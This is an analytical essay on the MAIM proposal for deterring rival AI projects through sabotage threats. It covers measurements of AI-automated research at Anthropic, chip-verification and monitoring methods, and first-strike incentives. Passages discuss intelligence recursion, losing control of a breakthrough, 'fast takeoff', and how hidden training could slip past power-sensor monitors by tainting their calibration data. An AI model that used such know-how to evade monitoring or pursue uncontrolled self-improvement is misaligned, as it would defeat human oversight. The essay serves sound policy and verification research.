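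A company could also cross the line without meaning to, and it is hard to deter a company from something it doesn't know it is about to do. MIRI points out that a model that leads the field in programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can extend its abilities after training, for example with software that lets it work as an agent.

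### How close was the line in 2026?

Evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports all three objections to some degree. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

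*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each category, and a separate Claude model then rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to rate that product's contribution. A scale like this can also make a gradual change look sudden. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only once AI does most of it, so if many tasks pass that point in the same few months, the total rises sharply even though each task has changed only a little.

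By Hendrycks's definition, Anthropic had not crossed the line in August, because people still directed the work. But it already had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at once that month, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Only human direction separated this from a recursion, and a rival can't see from satellite images whether people are directing the agents.

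A project can approach the line gradually. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent of its newly merged code by May 2026. No day in those 15 months stands out as the moment for a rival to object.

The best support for the objection that the line comes too late is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Lorica (2026) summarises the work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in the computing power used to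 train models did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Still, AI may have nearly doubled the pace of progress at a leading company before completely taking over any of the measured work, and a red line at full automation would allow that speedup.

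### At what percentage should a rival act?

A foreign official who reads that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research might ask whether to worry at 26, 50 or 90 per cent. The percentage is a poor guide to when to worry, as a simple calculation shows. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast.

| Share of work that AI does | Speed of research |
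|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. A government that attacked at 26 per cent would hit a project only slightly faster than before. If it waited until 95 per cent, it would face research at 20 times the old speed, and the next four points could raise that to 100 times.

The table simplifies the real relationship. METR's estimate of a doubling is higher than the table's 1.35, perhaps because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. But experiments need computer time, which limits the speedup even when researchers work faster.

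Experts also disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up AI progress overall. Anthropic had observed a gain of about fourfold and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger, which implies staff working some 40 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that about five times would be enough. A spy who stole Anthropic's productivity figures would still have to decide which estimate to believe.

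The speed of AI progress would be a better trigger than the share of work that is automated, and Anthropic's own safety rules include a threshold based on speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

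The company had been unsure for months. Its public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate only slightly below 2x and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

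A foreign government with only the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than Anthropic itself did. The disagreement was also about a threshold that the company had written for itself and could test with its own data. Governments trying to judge whether each other's projects had crossed a line would have less information and more reason to suspect the worst.

### What outsiders can see

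Governments can count chips and photograph data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities, and cite analyses finding a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its benchmark performance. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, replies that progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data, which satellite photographs don't show.

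Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies had needed for their leading models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication that Arnold quotes, took their surprise as a sign that American intelligence agencies had not warned them.

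R1 shows that a government watching chips can miss an important advance. It is weaker evidence that a government would miss a bid for dominance, since R1 brought DeepSeek closer to the leaders but not past them, and intelligence agencies presumably watch the leaders more carefully. However, DeepSeek wanted the world to know about R1, and a secret project would be harder to find.

By December 2026 there was similar evidence from inside a leading American company. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that model capabilities have grown in recent years mainly because of better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

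This mistake could make a government overlook a threat. An analyst who thinks a model needed three times as much compute as it did will also think a rival needs three times as many chips to match it, and may ignore a data centre that is large enough.

Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource, and the correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite may well be sound. The scaling laws they rely on span 15 orders of magnitude in compute, so an error by a factor of three hardly affects the correlation. Compute can distinguish a superpower's project from a terrorist group's, which is useful for nonproliferation, but it is much less useful for telling which of two giant companies is about to pull ahead.

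Speed makes poor measurements more dangerous. Arnold fears that a company could achieve a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival clearly understood what was happening. In the most extreme scenario Arnold mentions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", this takes minutes, hours or days. Even much slower progress could be too fast for observers to follow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of publicly available models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

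Arnold also worries that development is too widely dispersed to monitor. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies and laboratories building frontier models, often at several sites, and more in allied countries. Monitoring is easier for China in one respect, because security at the American companies is poor, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government and are probably harder to infiltrate. The United States does learn something from the models Chinese companies release openly.

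Dispersal is the least serious of these problems for now, because a recursion with thousands of agents would need more computing power than all but a few sites have. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, thought limited visibility was not yet a problem while security was "terrible" and there were few frontier data centres, but said states would eventually have to address it.

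Spying could make up for much of what satellites miss, but a spy who learns enough about a rival's model to judge how dangerous it is may also learn enough to copy it. As Arnold points out, the state being spied on can't easily tell which the spy intends, so espionage meant to keep the peace can look like an attempt to win the race. Fear of sabotage also gives a government a reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced. If the other side discovers the deception, it has more reason to fear what remains hidden.

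Even a rival with very good access might not be able to tell whether a project had crossed the line. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and much other confidential data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A capable intelligence service might steal the redacted evidence, but METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Spies would also worry that someone had planted the documents.

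### How often would an alarm be right?

These problems can lead a state to see a threat that isn't there or to miss a real one. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

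An example with invented numbers shows how the first mistake could become common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival has secretly begun a recursion. If it has, an intelligence agency raises the alarm 90 per cent of the time. If it hasn't, the agency raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
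|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No recursion | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 15.5 per cent, are correct. The agency judges most projects correctly, but harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones by so much that they produce most of the alarms.

A sensible government might attack anyway. Suppose it assigns a harm of 1 to the war its attack would cause and a harm of 10 to defeat. If the probability of a recursion is *p*, the expected harm is 10*p* from waiting and 1 from attacking. The government does better by attacking whenever *p* is more than 10 per cent, so an alarm that is right 15.5 per cent of the time is enough. If it attacked after every alarm, about 84 per cent of its attacks would be on projects that were not attempting a recursion.

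This assumes that an attack always stops the recursion and always causes a war. If sabotage worked only half the time, a government that attacked would still face half the original risk of defeat. The threshold for attacking would rise from 10 to 20 per cent, and the government would wait for better evidence. Unreliable sabotage weakens deterrence, but here it would also prevent a mistaken attack.

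A covert cyberattack lowers the threshold. If it always worked and had only a one-in-five chance of causing a war, its expected harm would be 0.2 and the threshold would fall to 2 per cent, which is no higher than the chance of a recursion before any alarm. The mild forms of sabotage that MAIM's supporters prefer are therefore the ones governments would be most tempted to use on weak evidence. Governments could make many more mistakes as a result, though each would do less harm.

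A second check would prevent most mistaken attacks. Suppose the government attacks only if another source, equally accurate and independent, confirms the alarm. In the original example, mistaken attacks fall from 98 to about 10, while missed recursions rise from two to about four. About 62 per cent of the confirmed alarms are correct. But two agencies that read the same forged document would make the same mistake, and a second check takes time.

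Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates this danger and that critics are wrong to blame MAIM. They are right that governments would be suspicious of each other's projects without MAIM. But MAIM encourages governments to prepare attacks and to treat readiness as a source of stability, so mistakes need to be less likely with it than without it. It relies mainly on inspection for this, which governments have not yet agreed on.

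### Can an imprecise line still deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja first reply to the critics that there would be time to react. They rely on projections that a recursion would take months to years, whereas David Abecassis, one of those critics, thinks it could take only days to weeks. The gradual changes at Anthropic fit the slower view better, but they came before any recursion and don't show how fast one would go. Some observers expect the next steps to come quickly, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

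Months might be enough to damage a data centre, but a government would first have to decide that the recursion was real. METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic with the company's cooperation. If a recursion made research ten times faster, those 11 weeks would bring more than two years of progress at the ordinary pace. The reply is convincing only if governments start watching well before a recursion and decide in advance what evidence would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, and say that better transparency would let states enforce earlier lines.

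Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has wanted to test the threshold. Laws often use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival would not know what to avoid if the threshold were as ill-defined as "AGI".

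Keeping the line ambiguous is a good way to counter salami slicing, because a company that doesn't know where the line is takes some risk with every step. If it knew that a rival would attack at exactly 50 per cent automation, it could safely go to 49.

But the comparisons make MAIM look better than they should. A country gives up little in peacetime by staying well away from the cyber threshold and not attacking power grids, whereas an AI company would have to give up much of its ordinary business to stay well away from automated research. Everyone also notices when a power grid fails, but METR and Anthropic struggled to tell how much AI had accelerated research. And a court can settle disagreements about what is "reasonable", but two rival governments have no such court, and the one making the threat might not know itself when it ought to act. Ambiguity may make companies and governments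 more cautious, but it also makes an attack more likely to surprise its victim.

Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reply is that governments should keep discussing how they would respond to specific developments, so that a vague line becomes clearer over time. Such talks could at least remove simple misunderstandings. For example, China could explain that it objects to AI choosing the research goals but not to AI writing the code.

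The companies have begun looking for measurable limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company commit not to pass certain points until it could better understand and monitor its AI. The points would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that, among other drawbacks, the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills like writing code and solving scientific problems. A model could therefore become much better at AI research while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

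Governments could adopt a similar limit, perhaps combined with tests of what the finished models can do. A number would be much easier to agree on than the meaning of "fully automated". But companies rarely publish their pretraining loss, and a rival can't work it out from satellite photographs or electricity bills, so even with a precise limit, each government would have to take the other's word that it was complying.

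## Could inspections replace spying?

Inspections would give governments better evidence about a rival's AI projects than the rival's word. They would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, making governments less likely to attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope that inspection results would limit any conflict to disabling AI projects.

Barnett and Scher write that each state in a standoff must be able to detect and stop dangerous work within its rival's breakout time, the time the rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Governments can make this easier by seeing more of each other's work. They can also lengthen the breakout time, for example by dismantling data centres.

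According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are genuine and follow the rules, and that nobody is using chips for undeclared work, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one.

### What each method can show

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
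| Satellite imagery | Where large data centres are | What they compute; small or disguised sites | In use |
| Chip location checks | That a chip is roughly where its owner claims | What it computes; chips in transit or storage | Possible with current chips, but not yet part of export enforcement |
| Tamper-evident cameras | Whether anyone moved or altered equipment | What the software is doing | In use at nuclear sites, proposed for AI |
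| On-site inspection | Which chips a site holds and whether they work | Activity between visits; undeclared sites | In use |
| Records of computation | Whether chips did only the declared work | Chips outside the system | Designs and laboratory tests |
| AI inspectors | Whether a project complies with a rule | How far to trust the verdict | Proposed only |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but that doesn't show which buildings the chips are in.

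*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers how a state might hide a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Satellites would probably detect the construction of an underwater site, especially if inspectors also tracked chip supplies, but a finished site would be much harder to find. A disguised industrial building would be a simpler way to hide the cluster, because equipment could arrive in ordinary deliveries and the staff would attract no attention. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of power to chips, the building would still need about 100 megawatts, which electricity records might reveal.

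A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

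Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects data from more than 1,400 of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would put tamper-proof cameras in data centres. Remote video inspections are less reliable because the owner could stage the scene or use AI to fake the video.

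Inspectors who visit in person are harder to fool, but they can still be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for servers that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works. A government could presumably arrange a more convincing deception than smugglers could.

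A working chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Inspectors had a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because the banned SS-20 missile looked identical to the permitted SS-25 from the outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how experts solved it with a minimally disruptive detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. They point out that there is no comparable physical measurement for detecting harm from AI in advance.

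### Recording what chips do

Under one proposal Ansari describes, a developer would save copies of a model's weights during training and give inspectors a hash of each, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. Inspectors could later have parts of the training repeated and check that the hashes matched. Ansari says this method still needs research, as do on-chip meters that count calculations. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature of the 20 in Ansari's survey.

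In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner would keep the original data, and inspectors could demand a random sample to check in a secure facility. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96), however much traffic there was. Nobody has built the device, though the researchers think a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The device is meant to catch the results of secret work as they leave the building, but an intelligence recursion could run inside for months before anyone needed to take out the finished model.

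Electrical sensors could detect secret AI training as it happens. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson trained the detection software only on data from permitted work, in which the chip was idle or running a finished model. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

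If that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated ones, since a large training run would set off many sensors at once. Cheating while the monitor is being set up is a more serious problem. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would not have had a clue from those alarms that something might be wrong.

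Kimpson summarises two other tests from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, in which software learned to recognise training from labelled examples. The software was 97 or 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions, but in the worst case it detected only 43 per cent of training disguised in an unfamiliar way.

These sensors are designed to detect training, which is only part of what Hendrycks wants to deter. A recursion would have to train new models, but it would also run existing models as researchers, and current sensors might not be able to tell that apart from serving customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that would scan the prompts, tool use and outputs of every model on monitored chips, including customers' work, for signs of forbidden research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have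 to monitor nearly every relevant cluster to be confident that no such research was happening.

Employees may know things that sensors miss, such as whether anyone still reads an AI's proposals before approving them. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers of verification, and think these could be ready soonest because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know what is being hidden and how loyal those people are. Automating research would reduce the number who need to know.

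Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors because human ones might learn or leak secrets. An AI could examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". Both governments would have to trust the inspector and the chips it ran on. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique could rule out chip tampering by a highly capable adversary. An inspector might also be unsure whether a project complied. METR's researchers remained very uncertain after weeks with confidential data at Anthropic, and a one-word verdict would hide that kind of uncertainty from the governments relying on it.

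Governments don't have to wait for all this technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more physical access can often substitute for it. Under the draft treaty, if inspectors couldn't be sure what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what they are doing, but switching them off could shut down the consumer services that MAIM's supporters want to protect.

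### Getting through the door

MIRI objects that using sabotage threats to get inspectors admitted is circular. The threat is supposed to persuade a rival to let them in, but the state making the threat can't tell when to carry it out until the inspectors are inside.

Satellites and spies provide some information without inspectors, and their mistakes might encourage owners to accept inspections. Suppose a harmless project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, and its owner would lose 50 in the attack that follows, for an expected loss of 5. If inspection removes that risk, the owner should accept it as long as the secrets it might lose are worth less than 5. If every owner of a harmless project accepted, a refusal would suggest that a project was dangerous. But the owner of a harmless project with secrets worth 10 would also refuse, so a rival couldn't tell whether a refusal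 was meant to protect secrets or hide a dangerous project.

A government could instead threaten to attack any site that turns inspectors away, since anyone can see a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a lack of cooperation is already presumed to be a violation. This policy would let the government detect violations without spying inside the sites, provided they are large enough for satellites to find. However, it would have to be willing to attack sites it had no other evidence against, some of which might be ordinary commercial data centres, and its rival might reasonably doubt that it would.

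MIRI suggests threatening something else, such as AI projects that aren't destabilising or assets unrelated to AI. The state making the threat would then have a target even if it couldn't identify the dangerous project. MIRI thinks this may be unprecedented and expects states to resist the blackmail. It also warns that anything a state revealed under pressure would need very close scrutiny. A coerced government could open its harmless sites to inspectors and conceal the others, much as Iraq let inspectors see the ruins of Osirak while its weapons work continued elsewhere.

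A voluntary exchange of visits avoids the problem because neither side has to prove wrongdoing first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND lists openness and shared technology among the ways to make a rival less inclined to attack. He adds that rewards work best if they continue only while the rival behaves well. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of starting early, for instance by tracking all AI chips or banning data centres in bunkers and submarines before anyone has much to hide.

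The United States could also make checks a condition of selling chips. Avellar and Grunewald expect methods developed for export controls to help monitor international agreements later. But export conditions wouldn't let China inspect American data centres, or let the United States inspect Chinese ones that run on Huawei's chips. Neither trade nor voluntary exchange requires a threat of sabotage, so if they succeeded, little of that success would be due to MAIM.

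### Secrets and targets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described a more general obstacle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement must let each side see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side's security suffers. If one government needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't agree, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

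In the 2025 volume, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI inspections face this problem. IAEA inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, because nuclear technology is mostly kept in separate facilities. AI, however, is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, and its civilian and military forms can be almost identical. An inspector who learned enough about a model to judge its purpose might also learn about its algorithms, its training data and the weaknesses of systems that use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and consider an "IAEA for AI" a fundamentally flawed way to govern the leading models.

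Their conclusion depends on how much an inspector has to see. The neutron detector worked because inspectors used it to answer one narrow question, and Cankaya and colleagues are trying to do the same for data centres by giving inspectors only fingerprints. If such devices proved reliable, more agreements would be possible. Until then, the methods ready for use tend to either reveal too little to settle the question or require a lot of access.

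Inspection can also help an attacker choose targets. Mueller warns that openness may reduce a rival's suspicions while making its attacks more effective. Someone who visits a data centre to count chips will also see the cooling and power equipment. MAIM's supporters should mind this less than most people, since they want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, but a government that has not accepted their reasoning will see only a security risk. Monitoring equipment could cause similar worries, because a device on every cable might also be able to disconnect the site. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

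Vaynman and Volpe propose the more modest goal of making military AI recognisable. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set it apart, for example with digital watermarks, special hardware or isolated networks, and would impose stricter terms on outsiders. Inspectors could then examine military systems without understanding the whole civilian industry.

This would help MAIM very little, because an intelligence recursion could take place in a commercial laboratory with no military systems. Vaynman and Volpe also say that their cartel could work only if reaching AGI first did not give one state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries, whereas MAIM is meant for a world in which reaching AGI first might give a state that advantage.

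### Does deterrence create a demand for inspection?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the wish to avoid sabotage to give governments a reason to overcome these difficulties.

Baker and colleagues cite the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that extreme danger can lead rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. Iran accepted nuclear limits and inspections in 2015 after years of threats and sanctions, but suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. Fear of an attack may therefore encourage openness more than an attack does.

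The demand might also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters inside AI chips, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to last only "some years". Governments that waited for a crisis before paying for this work would have to rely on cameras, visits and switched-off machines.

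So far, fear of sabotage does not seem to be driving research on inspection methods. The designs and experiments of 2025 and 2026 come largely from universities and independent research groups, and Avellar and Grunewald's near-term methods are mainly for enforcing export controls. The proponents' claim would have better support if a government offered access to its data centres after a rival had threatened them, or paid to develop monitoring devices that the rival would accept. The reason for the offer would matter, because an agreement after a serious AI accident could result more from a shared fear of the technology than from deterrence. The claim would look wrong if threatened governments scattered their chips, moved them underground and kept foreign visitors out.

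## Does the threat give each side a reason to strike first?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make governments more cautious. Critics fear the opposite, because a government that expects an attack on its AI project has reasons to hide the project, finish it sooner or attack first. If the critics are right, MAIM adds to the kind of structural risk its supporters want it to reduce.

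### The security dilemma

A country afraid of invasion might build a fortress near its border. Its neighbour sees a base for an attack and moves more troops to the area. Both have spent money and neither is safer, although neither wanted a war. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, other states feel less safe, and their response leaves everyone worse off. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

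AI fits both conditions fairly well. A few drones closed data centres in the Gulf for months, and a hall full of chips looks the same whether it serves customers or trains a model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments might therefore disagree about which of them is stronger, and go to war each expecting to win. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that enemy hackers had compromised its systems.

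Preparations meant to deter can look like preparations for an imminent attack. To disable a data centre at short notice, hackers usually have to break into its networks well in advance and keep their access secret. The government that sent them may see this access as a deterrent held in reserve, but an owner who discovers the intruders can't tell whether they plan to attack soon, or at all.

### Fearon's commitment problem

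War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is usually a peaceful deal both would prefer. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which arises because a state that is growing stronger can't make a believable promise not to use its future power.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Two states are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. War now is therefore worth 40 to each state, so both would prefer an even split, which gives them 50 each. But one state is rising and will soon have a 90 per cent chance of winning. War will then be worth 80 to it, so it will accept no less than 80 in a deal. That leaves at most 20 for the declining state, which does better to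 fight now for 40. The rising state would promise to keep the even split, which it prefers to a war today, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong.

In this example, the declining state has to fight only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 20 percentage points, which matches the two sides' combined losses from the war. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater. If they were 45 for each side, the fall would have to exceed 90 points, which is impossible for a state that starts with an even chance. If a cyberattack could settle the matter with losses of only 2 for each side, a fall of just over 4 points would justify it. Governments could therefore find cyberattacks worth using over much smaller shifts in power.

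The incentive to strike first therefore depends heavily on the size and speed of the shift in power. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, a government may never face a single step large enough to fight over. An intelligence recursion, by contrast, would be a large and sudden step that a government might fight to prevent.

Fearon himself doubts that AI will produce such a large shift between nuclear powers. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that no state could test a disarming nuclear strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys and move its weapons at random. He worries more that AI could help small groups build weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders' belief in a disarming strike may cause a war even if such a strike is technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor,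 thinks a state that expects a rival to neutralise its deterrent may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

### Could the leader promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) looks for ways the United States could assure other countries that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. This is difficult partly because penalties that look severe today may not matter later. A very large fine could be trivial to a government whose AI had multiplied the size of its economy. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

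Even if Beijing trusted the current administration, it would also have to guess how a later one would behave with powers that no official has ever held. Officials who sincerely want restraint today might change their minds as they got closer to dominance.

A state often shows that it is serious by making a sacrifice in advance, for example by mobilising troops in a crisis. Patell and Guest think this would work badly here. An aggressive government gains even more from avoiding an attack than a restrained one does, because it can go on to dominate everyone else, so it would make the same sacrifice to look restrained.

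The problem is easier to solve if the rival doubts that AI can confer a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries. If the rival puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, the combined chance of all three is 10 per cent. If American reassurances halve the last figure, the combined chance falls to 5 per cent, and a government that would attack at 8 per cent or more holds off. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the American promise has to hold only until then.

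Patell and Guest criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states can't trust rivals with superintelligence without considering whether a state could build that trust deliberately. The criticism is fair, but most of the trust-building methods that might work against a determined aggressor don't exist yet. For example, nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse to help dominate other countries, or how to prove to a foreign government that they would.

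### Reasons to hide, hurry and strike

Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned in March 2025 that MAIM could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They expected each government to study the other's AI with "an intensity verging on paranoia", because neither would know when the critical moment had arrived.

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes how the threat could lead to a pre-emptive spiral. Each government thinks that appearing close to superintelligence will lead its rival to attack. It reasons, "If they attack, we lose", and concludes that it must attack first. Each side knows the other is thinking the same way, which adds to the pressure to strike.

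But an attack on a Chinese data centre would not disable China's missiles or most of its hackers, so it would probably provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. Striking first protects a state only if it removes the rival's ability to strike. That might happen if the rival's best cyber weapons were AI systems running in the same data centre, or if the attack delayed the rival long enough for the attacker to build a superintelligence that could block any response. Otherwise, the main reason to attack is to stop the rival from winning the race. This is a strong reason, but it applies mostly to the side that thinks it is losing, whereas Arnold's spiral would give both sides a reason to attack.

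The leader, meanwhile, has a reason to hurry. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone sabotages it could then prevent an attack. Suppose a project faces a 5 per cent chance of crippling sabotage each month. It has a 54 per cent chance of surviving if development takes a year, but a 74 per cent chance if the developers skip safety tests and finish in six months. The threat of sabotage, which is meant to slow development, could therefore make it faster and less careful.

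A supporter of MAIM would answer that the threat is conditional. A developer that stays below the red line and admits inspectors would not be attacked, so it has no need to rush. This holds for a government that has decided to comply, but one that has decided to cross the line, or that doubts compliance will protect it, has a strong reason to cross quickly.

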